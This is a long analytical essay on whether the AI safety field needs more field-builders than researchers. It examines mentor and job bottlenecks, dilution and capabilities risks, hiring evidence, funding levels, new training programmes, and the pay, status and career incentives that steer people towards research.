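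A two-to-four-hour task is about what a mentor might give a beginner for an afternoon, so the figures weaken the case for training people to carry out small experiments. Their implications for more experienced people depend on how human and machine effort combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. If the efforts add, a person's work becomes a shrinking share of a growing total. If they multiply, people become managers of AI researchers, limited by how well they can direct and judge the output. Expertise gained now would then be worth far more later, which would strengthen the case for field-building because recruits do most of their work towards the end of the period.

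That reply is a reason to train a smaller number of people deeply rather than give many a first course. It also depends on those people having enough time to use what they learn. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most areas of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. People would then still be needed for safety work after machines had taken over much of the capabilities work, but they would have less time to do it.

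The commenter who worried about people falling behind AI agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communication. If a field-builder's recruits brief legislators, T depends more on when governments and companies make their main decisions than on when a model can run an experiment.

### Too few mentors and jobs

Recruits need someone to teach them and someone to employ them. In its 2023 post *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS said it was trying to expand AI safety research as fast as was prudent "given the available mentorship and scholarly talent". If each of the ten people in the model takes five hours of a mentor's time a week for three months, the mentors together lose 650 hours of research time a year, about a third of a working year. Over five years that is 1.6 units of research, which raises the break-even uplift from 7 points to 9. On a two-year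 horizon, the break-even uplift rises from 32 points to 42. Mentors lose less time when several newcomers share a mentor or help with the mentor's own project.

Applicants, by contrast, are plentiful. Kairos received 6,000 applications for a recent round of SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the new applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones also rose. With eleven or twelve applicants for each place, one more person publicising SPAR would probably change little. One more person finding mentors could open places immediately, as could the research managers Kairos plans to hire to support less experienced mentors. The field could easily have enough people attracting applicants and too few finding or supporting mentors.

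Jobs may be the tighter limit, since the research fellowships offer far more places each year than the number of researchers the field has been adding. Suppose employers fill the same number of posts whatever field-builders do, and the candidate who misses out would have produced 0.7 units a year. A recruit who produces 0.8 then adds only 0.1, and the field-builder's five-year total falls from 7.2 to 0.9. The researcher also takes a post that somebody else would have filled, so she adds 0.3 a year, or 1.5 in total, which is now more than the field-builder adds.

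MATS answered in 2023 that some of its alumni create jobs. Three had already started organisations or teams, including Apollo Research, that were hiring researchers. MATS also expected new employers and funders to appear as interest in AI grew. It counted a return to academia or industry as a success if the person did more safety work there or gained skills for a later job.

More recently, one of Bergal's commenters predicted that donors from Anthropic would soon bring much more money into AI safety than there are good people and projects to spend it on. Donors can fund jobs fairly quickly, but someone has to set up and run the organisations that offer them. This is why *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* lists founders and programme managers among the scarcest people in the field. If that is right, field-builders can help create jobs by training founders, whereas training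 another hundred junior researchers would add to the competition for existing ones.

### Whether growth dilutes the field

An influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because rapid growth would dilute the quality of the field. But average quality can fall while total output rises. If a hundred people who each produce one unit a year gain fifty colleagues who each produce half a unit, the average falls from 1 to 0.83 and the total rises from 100 to 125. The newcomers do damage only if they make the others worse, for example by taking up their time or spreading bad ideas. In this example, the gain disappears if the original hundred become 25% less productive.

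Critics worried that newcomers would adopt their mentors' assumptions without examining them, leaving the field larger but less able to notice its mistakes. MATS responded by requiring each fellow to write a research plan a month into the in-person programme, stating which danger the project addressed and how the work was supposed to help. It also mixed fellows from different research groups in housing and discussions, and told them to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them ("download but don't defer"). Several fellows changed mentors as their interests diverged, which suggests some independence, but a fellow could still write a careful plan around an assumption she had never questioned.

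Bergal lists other dangers on the public side of field-building, which are misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who go on to make the field worse. She names Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud, as a substantial negative. She judges that the good has outweighed the harm, but says this is an intuition about the whole record.

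In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argued that a popular movement for AI safety was likely to do more harm than good. One can accept this and still want more trained specialists. A course can prepare fifty engineers for jobs in evaluations without recruiting any activists, and a programme with twelve applicants per place can turn down people it thinks would lower the standard. But the same institution can do both kinds of work, and Leicht noted that MATS itself had begun to steer young people towards movement-building.

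### Recruits who advance AI capabilities

The skills used to make a model safer can also help a company make it more powerful. In 2023 MATS replied to this worry that its typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would probably have worked on AI anyway. It advertised mainly through AI safety networks, required applicants to know the subject, and paid much less than an industry internship. These choices should put off people who only want a job in AI.

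MATS also estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth as much as five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS has since raised this to about a hundred in a comment on Bergal's essay, though he said ten was not a crazy figure. He added that about eight MATS alumni have jobs in safety for every one with a job in capabilities.

These estimates make the harm from alumni who go into capabilities look small. At the high end of MATS's range, a capabilities researcher does a fifth as much harm as a safety researcher does good, so one capabilities researcher cancels 2.5% of the good done by eight safety researchers. Cancelling all of it would take forty times as much harm. But these comparisons of harm and good are the judgements of people who run the programme. The proportion of alumni going into capabilities may also have grown, or MATS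 may have become better at detecting them. An earlier alumni survey, which another commenter cited, implied about three people in capabilities for every hundred in safety jobs, while the eight-to-one ratio implies more than twelve.

Another objection would apply even if every graduate worked on safety. A commenter on Kairos's funding announcement imagined that AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and that high salaries attract enough capabilities researchers. The supply of safety researchers would then limit progress, and training one more would let a company make use of nine more capabilities researchers. Progress might depend on safety researchers in this way because customers won't buy a powerful model that often misbehaves.

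The organiser of a university group replied that Kairos selects for people who want AI to go well and teaches them to ask whether a job at an AI company would help. The organiser also argued that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, because safety is more neglected. The critic was rightly unconvinced, because neglect doesn't matter if the scarce workers are the ones who speed everything up. The critic wanted a robust programme that encourages people to leave jobs in which they are making things worse.

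How much field-building speeds up AI companies depends on whether a shortage of safety researchers is slowing them down. Bergal thinks future field-building will speed up AI only slightly, because so much money and talent is now entering the field for other reasons. Her argument is stronger for ordinary machine-learning skills, which the companies can easily hire elsewhere, than for rare skills that make a model both safer and easier to sell.

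The risk therefore varies between programmes. One commenter on Bergal's essay is confident that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and proposes checking whether it puts people in jobs that reward them for making AI more powerful or gaining power themselves, or in jobs that mainly reward them for helping people understand what is happening. By that test, a fellowship that sends most of its graduates to AI companies needs a separate risk estimate from one that sends most of them to government, even if both report eight safety jobs for every capabilities job.

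## The evidence that field-builders are in short supply

An employer who advertises a post learns how many people could fill it, which a head count can't show. If only one person could do the job and she drops out, the post stays empty, but an employer with thirty capable candidates can lose one and hire someone almost as good. Hiring records are therefore direct evidence of whether field-building is under-supplied, provided that employers judge applicants for research and field-building posts by similar standards. The case for a shortage also relies on the opinions of people who know the field well, and on signs that its funders have more money than people to put it to use.

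### What employers report

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation wrote that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Posts outside research may attract hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer applicants meet the core requirements, which are commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They based this on their own hiring and conversations with about thirty senior leaders. They argued that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and that this now limits how much of the field's money and how many of its ideas turn into work. They did not claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher.

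These figures are rough. Kairos and Constellation didn't say how many hiring rounds they covered, and they kept the employers anonymous because they hadn't asked permission to share the results. They also took their non-research examples mainly from jobs that require more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides, so easy hires for jobs such as accounting would hardly have affected the comparison.

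80,000 Hours gives an example from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which runs a three-month fellowship for people who want policy jobs. One round drew thousands of applications, but when IAPS tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship at the same time, it heard from only a few qualified people. Both openings were at IAPS, so the employer's reputation can't explain the difference. But the example compares all the fellowship applicants with only the qualified job applicants. If 3,000 people applied for 25 fellowships and 2% of them were qualified, there would be 60 qualified applicants, or between two and three for each place, which is not so different from "a few" for one job.

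The research side may have fewer suitable applicants than its application numbers suggest. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the May 2026 overview of hiring, many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants and still have unfilled places. Either they too can't find enough people who meet their standard, or the standard is too high. 80,000 Hours also says the best candidate for an AI safety job is often much better than the second best, so even a research post with many qualified applicants may be hard to fill well.

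In 2026, two people who were trying to move into AI safety from business and technology did a separate investigation. They approached about twenty organisations, heard from twelve, and published their first findings after seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from field-building and governance organisations. They learned of the Kairos and Constellation report only as they were finishing their own, so their work is a partial check on it.

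The investigators heard a more mixed story in their interviews. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half the roles they fill in a year are close to operations. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring for such roles was not among its main problems, because a referral had solved its latest difficulty. All but one of the participants said or implied that employers most often hired through personal contacts. The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether the whole field lacks generalists or whether each employer runs short only between someone leaving and a friend recommending a replacement. The interviews also suggested that keen junior generalists may be plentiful, and that the people in short supply are those with years of experience in management, government or communications.

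### Who counts as qualified

Employers decide who is qualified, so a strict enough standard can create a shortage by itself. Critics most dispute the requirement that candidates know about AI safety. If a good manager can learn what she needs in three weeks, employers are turning away people they could use, though they are probably right to reject her if it would take her a year.

An operations manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects told Kairos and Constellation that a really good manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks, whereas skill in managing people and projects is much harder to teach. One of the report's authors replied that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week. The author said that newcomers tend to start with mistaken ideas about the field's priorities, and that learning better ones can take months and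 often doesn't happen. The author accepted that larger organisations can hire outsiders more easily because their jobs are more specialised.

Employers have had mixed experiences of hiring people from outside AI safety. Several of the senior staff in the 2026 interviews thought a competent professional needs only weeks to learn enough for most generalist roles, though they disagreed about research managers. One organisation had hired somebody with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and that person soon made it much more efficient. But someone who runs introductory courses said hiring from outside had gone badly because context mattered so much. Their organisation now trains its own facilitators and offers jobs to volunteers who get things done.

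Training someone from outside the field costs little relative to the field's budgets. Kairos advertises generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000 a year, and more in expensive cities, so three months spent only learning would cost roughly $26,000 to $36,000 in salary. The bigger obstacles are the time it takes to teach a new hire and the difficulty of letting them go if they don't work out. An organisation of three people has good reason to avoid that risk. As organisations grow to fifteen or twenty people, they can hire more people who know how to run things but don't yet know the field.

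Employers may also be looking in the wrong places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, except among organisers of effective altruism groups. When one reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because no community brings together field-builders from different causes and their job titles rarely mention field-building. Another reader still found the claim astounding, and pointed to the environmental, labour, religious and voter registration movements. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, alone has about four million members and chapters in every state. The evidence of a shortage would be stronger if employers had advertised for community organisers or membership directors and found nobody suitable.

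### What people in the field think

80,000 Hours spoke to leaders of organisations throughout the AI safety field. They broadly agreed that field-building is among the most valuable kinds of work in the field, that many people in direct work should be doing it instead, and that good field-builders are very hard to hire. 80,000 Hours doesn't say in its guide how many leaders it spoke to, how it chose them, or what any dissenters thought.

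To support her claim that many marginal hires would do more good in field-building, Asya Bergal asked several people outside her team what they thought. Julian Hazell, then a colleague on AI governance, said he would move "a decent number" of people from research and policy into capacity-building if he could. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed that the work is "underdone and underrated" but put more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their own projects. He thinks the two complement each other.

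Greenblatt's version could increase the amount of field-building without anyone changing jobs. If each of the 516 technical researchers in McAleese's count spent two more hours of a forty-hour week on field-building, the field would gain the equivalent of about 26 full-time field-builders, more than a quarter of the 98 it has. Researchers could use those hours to mentor or speak at a workshop, but someone else would still have to run the workshop programme.

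Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, gave the most useful reply when he questioned how many of the marginal hires could do the job. If half of them could, persuading researchers to switch might end the shortage quickly. If only one in fifty could, persuading all of the roughly one thousand other people on McAleese's list to switch would produce about twenty founders and early leaders, so persuasion couldn't do much about the shortage.

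Shlegeris also compared MATS with his own organisation, Redwood, as two ways of getting more technical safety research done. MATS trains and supports other researchers, while Redwood does research itself. He found it very unclear which had worked better, but called MATS "at the very least competitive" and said that any rule of thumb that would have kept people from joining MATS early now looks badly wrong. However, MATS is one of the field's most successful programmes, so someone deciding whether to start a new one would also want to know about those that closed or never attracted good applicants.

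Greenblatt and Shlegeris run Redwood, a research organisation that could lose staff if people took Bergal's advice, so their support is stronger evidence than a field-builder's would be. However, they are not entirely disinterested, because Bergal's employer funds Redwood. Shlegeris also began by saying that he didn't know what her team was currently funding.

The other supporters of the claim are even more closely connected. 80,000 Hours cites both Bergal and the estimates from Kairos and Constellation, and thanks Bergal for comments on a draft. Kairos and Constellation refer their readers to Bergal and 80,000 Hours. Kairos credits Bergal with helping to shape its strategy, and her team funds all three organisations. A reader of all of them therefore hears mainly from one circle of colleagues. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* has a similar weakness. Its author admits that it relies heavily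 on a few people who publish a lot, especially Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, Ryan Kidd and MATS. The author had been around the field for four months and had entered it through a fellowship for field-builders.

People who run these programmes have an interest in believing the programmes are needed, but they also know more than anyone else about trying to staff them. The best remedy would be to publish data that outsiders could check, such as how long each post stayed open, how many people applied, and why the employer rejected applicants.

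### Field-building has plenty of money

Field-building is not short of money. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, spent about as much on field-building in 2025 as on technical research. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million that year, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the funder's grants for technical AI safety at $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. The team's 11 people make up a third of Coefficient Giving's capacity for AI grantmaking.

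Dividing these sums by the number of people gives about $1.5 million for each of the 98 field-builders and $300,000 for each of the 516 technical researchers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because fellowships spend much of their budgets on stipends, housing and computing for fellows, many of whom are doing research, and because AI companies pay their own researchers. Still, a lack of funding is unlikely to be the reason there are few field-builders.

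Budgets have since grown much larger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These categories don't include policy, so the totals don't show how field-building compares with policy work.

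Some of the largest recent grants went to research organisations, but Kairos's grant is of a similar size.

| Recipient | Main work | Grant | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Alignment research | $160 million | Not stated | Not known |
| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | More than $70 million | 2 years | More than $35 million |
| Kairos | Field-building | $50 million | 2 years | $25 million |
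| Epoch AI | Data and research on AI progress | $68 million | 3 years | About $23 million |

Kairos will receive slightly more per year than Epoch AI, one of the best-known sources of data on AI.

A shortage of founders matters more when money is plentiful. If each new programme needs one capable founder and $1 million, a funder with $60 million who can find only forty founders will start forty programmes and have $20 million left over. Another founder could use some of that money to start a programme, whereas another $1 million would go unspent. In practice, a funder can also pay higher salaries or expand existing programmes, but the more it does this, the less each additional dollar is likely to achieve and the more a new founder is worth.

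### Grantmakers as a test case

Grantmakers turn money into projects, so a shortage of people should be easiest to see among them. The count of 98 field-builders excludes them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats Hazell's estimate that between 30 and 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If these grantmakers now direct $1 billion a year in total, each directs roughly $17 million to $33 million on average.

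Coefficient Giving advertised for more grantmakers in May 2026. It expected each recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year, and said that when a strong candidate turned down an offer, it often hired nobody instead. It extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

The funder's growth up to then fits the idea that a shortage of staff had limited its grantmaking. Its technical safety team tripled in about a year, and its grants slightly more than tripled. But the team may also have grown because there was more work worth funding. The chief executive wrote in a letter that better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, and credited much of the growth to a detailed call for research proposals.

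One reader of the advertisement, who sometimes makes grants for a different fund, questioned how a shortage of grantmakers could leave money unspent. He named five organisations, including MATS and METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well, in which case Coefficient Giving could simply send them the money. One of its grantmakers replied that an organisation with room for more money might be looking for other donors, might have uses for the money that were good but not good enough, might have had a grant too recently for the team to look again, or might be waiting its turn. Only the last two reasons involve a lack of staff. The second is what one would expect if extra money for existing organisations were already achieving less.

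A shortage of grantmakers doesn't put a fixed limit on spending. Later in 2026 Coefficient Giving found ways to spend more with the staff it had. It shortened its investigations and changed its rules so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It also made bigger grants, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It approved one grant of $10 million, for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, twelve days after the first conversation.

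Coefficient Giving still names staff time as its main constraint. Renewing a grant to a good organisation can be quick, but creating a new organisation takes much longer, because somebody has to notice that it is missing, find a founder and help with the first plans. The chief executive's letter describes this work as far more labour-intensive per dollar at first, though it can prove worthwhile later. An additional grantmaker is therefore likely to be most useful where no suitable organisation exists yet, but she will need to find founders, who may also be scarce.

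Grantmakers themselves disagree about who is qualified. Hazell suggested that the job called for perhaps six years of work experience. His former colleague disagreed, citing Hazell himself and three others whom the funder had hired during or soon after their studies. All four had moved a great deal of money within eighteen months. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. If recent graduates can do the job well, the pool of possible grantmakers is large, unless the funder in practice hires from only a couple of universities.

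### The money expected from Anthropic

The prediction that there will soon be more money than people to use it depends largely on Anthropic, whose founders and employees have promised to give away much of their stock. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's charitable commitments were worth about $144 billion at the share price of 23 November. They consist of a company fund worth $74 billion, shares pledged by employees, and the company's matching gifts. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can change their minds.

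Very little of this money can reach charities yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and the founders may have to wait up to a year. The company fund has no timetable for making grants. Donors can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity but don't have to pay out any of it in a given year.

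No one knows how much will go to AI safety, either. Charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share. But AI safety is so small that a tiny fraction would transform it. One per cent of $144 billion is $1.4 billion, comparable to what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026. The field's few dozen grantmakers would struggle to spend that carefully in a single year.

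Earlier experience is a reason not to count on the pledged money. In 2022 the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company, FTX, offered large sums for AI safety, and many people left their jobs to start organisations. FTX collapsed within the year, leaving more people competing for roughly the same amount of money as before. Anthropic is a very different company, but its share price fell on its second and third days of trading, and the value of the pledges depends on that price. Training field-builders now is reasonable preparation for money that may arrive in the spring, but whether the field is short of them today depends on its existing budgets.

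### Founders, mentors and other scarce people

MATS, Kairos and Constellation all regard founders as scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* looked for solid evidence of a shortage and found none. Its author guessed that a few tens of AI safety organisations start each year, and knew of no incubator that had published anything about a lack of promising founders. She suspected that the field could use more founders, but thought it might equally have enough potential founders and too little support for them. A shortage of founders would call for recruiting, while a shortage of support would call for money, legal help and advice.

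There is better evidence that the field lacks experienced researchers. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that employers can't find enough senior people to supervise new researchers, so they accept only newcomers who can already work with little help. Research can therefore be short of people even when a post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, since most applicants are junior and the shortage is of people to mentor them.

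Other specialists are also hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis showing that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills. The overview also mentions a need for policy staff who understand the technology and for experienced political operators. Among generalists, it highlights heads of operations and chiefs of staff.

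Most of these people are experienced. The field has nearly tripled in three years, so it is bound to have few people with a decade's experience in any job. Showing that field-building is shorter of people than research would require comparing jobs at the same level of seniority. The hiring evidence doesn't include this comparison, and it may partly reflect a comparison between entry-level research jobs and management jobs that require a track record.

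Research managers, for example, are among the hardest people to find, according to the overview, and they count as field-builders when they work at a fellowship. A researcher who switches to this job adds a field-builder and also eases the shortage of mentors. She doesn't need to have been an outstanding researcher, which makes this one of the more convincing cases for changing jobs.

### New programmes since April 2026

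Training for generalists has expanded quickly since Kairos and Constellation described how little of it there was. In the new MATS track for founders and field-builders, fellows build and launch something with weekly guidance from people who have done it before. MATS said it created the track because organisations lack managers and money is growing faster than the ability to use it, reasons similar to those Kairos and Constellation gave. The first fellows were due to finish on 4 December 2026, so it is too early for results. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the track again for winter 2027, with mentors such as Dewi Erwan of BlueDot.

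Early-career generalists who had struggled to enter the field set up Gen Stream in London for people at an earlier stage than those the Generator Residency takes. Its organisers warn that a round may not go ahead if too few suitable people apply. Kairos plans to open an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious AI safety projects, and hopes some will come from the staff of AI companies.

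Kairos calls the first round of the Generator Residency successful in an advertisement for someone to lead the programme, but it gives no figures for how many residents found jobs. The organisers allowed a year for that, so the round can't be judged fairly until August 2027. The clearest results so far are the programmes that came out of the residency, such as M3 and the Longitude DC Intensive, which some residents launched within a few months. Some of them might have done so without the residency, and it is too soon to know whether the projects will last.

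Kairos itself grew from three people to twelve in 2026 while describing generalists as a bottleneck, and then advertised ten more jobs. A well-funded employer with good contacts can evidently find suitable people. Hires from research or from outside the field would have increased the number of field-builders, but any from other field-building organisations would have left vacancies there.

Kairos has also noticed many more people moving from research into generalist work since April, so the figure of zero to five qualified applicants may be going out of date. The same employers could check this by counting again in their next hiring rounds, this time recording how many rejected applicants lack only knowledge of AI safety.

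## Why people who could do field-building choose research

Students who run university AI safety groups already do field-building when they recruit members, find speakers and advise their friends on careers. Yet most of those in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship have gone on to research, even though 80,000 Hours thinks their experience suits them to field-building. They may choose research for its prestige, pay and career prospects, or they may prefer the work itself. The reason matters to funders because they can change a job's rewards more easily than people's tastes.

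### Status

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that people in AI safety admire researchers and prolific writers more than those who start organisations or train others, and that this drives talented founders and field-builders away. He traces the attitude to effective altruism and to the rationalists, a community centred on the forum LessWrong whose members try to reason more accurately. The founders of both movements were mostly academics or tech workers who did not run organisations. Kidd says rationalists prize "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, over "king power", such as recruiting and directing many researchers.

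Kidd's evidence is mostly observation. He says that founders who appear on the 80,000 Hours podcast nearly always have research-heavy roles, and that BlueDot, Constellation and MATS get little attention. He doesn't count the interviews, though that would be easy to do. He admits that he has less support for his claims than he would like, and he declares a conflict of interest because he is a founder and field-builder.

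A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought the best organisations had founders who wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of AI risk while running them. The commenter argued that a company that makes something useless soon loses its customers, but an AI safety nonprofit gets no such warning, so more depends on its leaders' judgement. Public writing lets other people check that judgement. The commenter thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost none of its staff were great researchers. Kidd replied that founders should test their ideas on other people, but that this needn't mean publishing original research.

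If the commenter is right, some of the prestige of writing helps the field choose its leaders. That is a much stronger reason to be careful about who runs a new fellowship than to look down on the programme manager who keeps it going.

### Career value

80,000 Hours wants more people to become field-builders but acknowledges the disadvantages. Helping to organise an AI policy fellowship sounds less impressive to people outside the field than studying the leading AI models or advising a senator on technology. Field-builders also tend to cover many subjects shallowly, speak at fewer conferences and have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. After two years, a programme manager who has run an excellent programme may have little with her name on it to show an employer, whereas a researcher can show her papers.

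According to 80,000 Hours, people generally find it easier to move from direct work, such as research, to field-building than the other way around. Someone who can't decide between research and field-building therefore has a good reason to start with research, because she can change her mind later. Some will switch, but others will have become too good at research, or too well paid, to want to.

The disadvantage may be small within AI safety. 80,000 Hours says that many senior staff at AI safety organisations began as field-builders. It adds that field-builders meet a lot of people and can see a successful project grow from a pilot to hundreds of participants in a year or two. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses three years of advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board and finds that those for leadership posts most often asked for management skills combined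 with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills mattered little.

Automation could also reduce the career value of research. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement and people skills. MATS said it hadn't formally checked how well a similar report from 2024 had held up. Still, a student who chooses research because it looks safer may be relying on a shrinking job market.

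### Pay

80,000 Hours says the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, but the difference depends heavily on the employer. For field-building, the comparison below uses generalist and senior posts that Kairos advertised in 2026. For research, it uses Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and two posts at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which the job board Jobera listed in May 2026.

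| Employer | Job | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos | Generalist | $105,000–$145,000, up to $200,000 in the Bay Area |
| Kairos | Programme manager or head of a team | $140,000–$195,000, up to $270,000 in the Bay Area |
| Center for AI Safety | Senior research engineer | $170,000–$230,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Senior research scientist | $200,000–$250,000 |
| METR | Researcher | $250,000–$450,000 |
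| Anthropic | Alignment researcher or engineer | $350,000–$500,000, plus shares |

A generalist at Kairos in the Bay Area earns at least $150,000 less than an alignment researcher at Anthropic, before counting the researcher's shares. METR, though a nonprofit, describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as competitive with those at the top AI labs. The Center for AI Safety pays much less. Kairos's maximum salary for senior staff in the Bay Area is higher than the Center's maximum for a senior research scientist, so field-builders don't always earn less than researchers at nonprofits.

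Anthropic's high salaries also reflect what other companies would pay the same people. Anthropic looks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering. Someone without that experience could not get the job, so they would not be giving up an Anthropic salary by joining Kairos. The pay gap matters most for people who are good at both kinds of work, such as an engineer who could also run a fellowship.

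Starting pay explains less of this choice. MATS pays fellows on its track for founders and field-builders the same stipend as research fellows, though a student choosing between the tracks may already be thinking about what researchers earn five years later.

### The missing ladder

An aspiring researcher can see each step from a first course to a junior post. 80,000 Hours says field-building has no similar path because its jobs vary too much and it has too few training programmes. According to Kairos and Constellation, the usual route is to run a strong university group and then hope that a field-building organisation offers a job. According to Asya Bergal's essay on capacity-building, Kidd instead got in by sending one of the MATS organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme. He was finishing his research there at the time, and they invited him to help run it.

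Doing research also gets people references. When hiring, the employers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. A research fellow spends three months with a mentor whom a future employer may trust, and can help the mentor in return by running experiments. A commenter on Asya Bergal's essay similarly argued that newcomers who can't contribute to research will get fewer opportunities because mentors and collaborators gain little from working with them.

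One would-be generalist, who later helped interview employers about the shortage, had spent years setting up departments and processes in architecture and IT consultancies. He found about six programmes for people like him, all very competitive, and considered entering the field through research instead. Kairos and Constellation think this happens often. They think research fellowships are better at turning people who are open-minded about their careers into researchers than at keeping those researchers open to other work.

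The ladder explanation doesn't easily explain Pathfinder, which offers a first step into field-building, because most participants leave field-building afterwards. The lack of a second step could be the reason. But many students probably run a group to learn about AI safety and meet researchers, and would go into research no matter how many field-building programmes there were.

Research is also hard to get into. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd says applications from would-be fellows are growing by 80% a year, while the number of people working in AI safety research is growing by 25%. At those rates, the number of applicants per researcher rises by 44% a year. If people were choosing mainly by their chance of getting a job, more of them would stop applying.

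### Work that appears on other people's records

Field-building produces a large positive externality, meaning that it benefits the whole field, including people who don't pay for it. Researchers can show every future employer their papers, but when a field-builder helps someone build a career, the papers and promotions that follow appear on that person's record. The field-builder's reward depends on how much of the benefit other people trace back to her. This is one reason she may have less prestige, a thinner CV and a weaker case for a pay rise than a researcher who has done less good.

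The earlier example of a field-builder who reaches ten people a year shows how this could change a decision. Over five years she adds 7.2 researcher-years of work through her recruits, compared with 5 for a researcher. Suppose employers reward people in proportion to the work they credit to them, and credit researchers with all of their own work. If they credit the field-builder with half of her recruits' work, she is rewarded for only 3.6 years. She would then be rewarded more for doing research, even though she adds more work to the field as a field-builder. Her reward would be the same in both careers only if employers credited her with about 69% of her recruits' work.

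Researchers also create benefits they aren't paid for. But people who use a published method normally cite its inventor, and the citations help her find her next job, while field-builders have no equivalent of a citation.

The gap between private reward and social value should matter less in AI safety than in most professions, because many people enter the field to do good. Someone who cares only about reducing the risk from AI would count all 7.2 years, regardless of who got the credit. But she would still want to know whether her work was succeeding, and 80,000 Hours warns that field-builders work hard on something "whose impact you may never fully see". A funder that sees the impact could close part of the gap by paying for it.

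### Preference, ability and urgency

Perhaps many researchers would turn down field-building even if it brought them more money and esteem. A person who chose mathematics because she loves hard problems may not enjoy booking venues or settling a dispute between a fellow and a mentor. She may also be much better at research. By contrast, Rachel Weinberg, whom Bergal interviewed, took a semester off university to study AI safety, decided that research didn't interest her, and later founded The Curve.

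Kidd also explains the choice by temperament, which fits awkwardly with his argument about status. He thinks the people most alert to catastrophic risks from AI tend to be sceptical, cautious and interested in theory, whereas founders need to be comfortable with risk and quick to launch things. If he is right, giving founders more prestige won't turn many cautious theorists into founders. The field would do better to look for people who already like starting organisations and interest them in AI safety.

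Others may choose research because they expect powerful AI soon and think they have no time to train anyone. Kairos and Constellation list anxiety about short timelines among the reasons fewer people had been aiming for generalist jobs. They also mention the growth of research programmes and the disappearance of some older ways in. A few years ago, they say, newcomers could more easily start a project and get noticed because so little existed. Someone who chooses research because she thinks time is short is judging where she can do the most good, so evidence that recruits become useful within months might persuade her to switch, but a higher salary probably wouldn't.

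People have recently moved from research into generalist work. This is some evidence against the idea that fixed preferences explain the shortage, because tastes rarely change so quickly. New programmes and publicity could explain the move, and so could competition for research jobs, if some of those who moved had failed to get the ones they wanted.

### Data that would separate incentives from preferences

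MATS may already have some of the most useful evidence. Its applicants fill in one general form and can then apply to several tracks, including research and field-building. Anyone offered both would get the same stipend and the same name on their CV from either. If nearly all of them chose research, low pay during training could not be the reason. They would have to prefer the work itself or expect a better career afterwards. If very few people applied to both, researchers and field-builders would look like two mostly separate groups, and Bergal's suggestion that many new researchers could switch would be harder to believe.

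A survey could separate the remaining explanations. Researchers could choose between a research job at $150,000 and a field-building job at the same salary, then at $200,000, and then with a guaranteed research job to return to. People who switched when the salary rose would be responding to pay, and those who switched for the guarantee would be worried about their careers. Some would refuse every offer. Respondents give up nothing by answering a hypothetical question, so it would be better to compare their answers with what people did when they had real offers from both kinds of employer.

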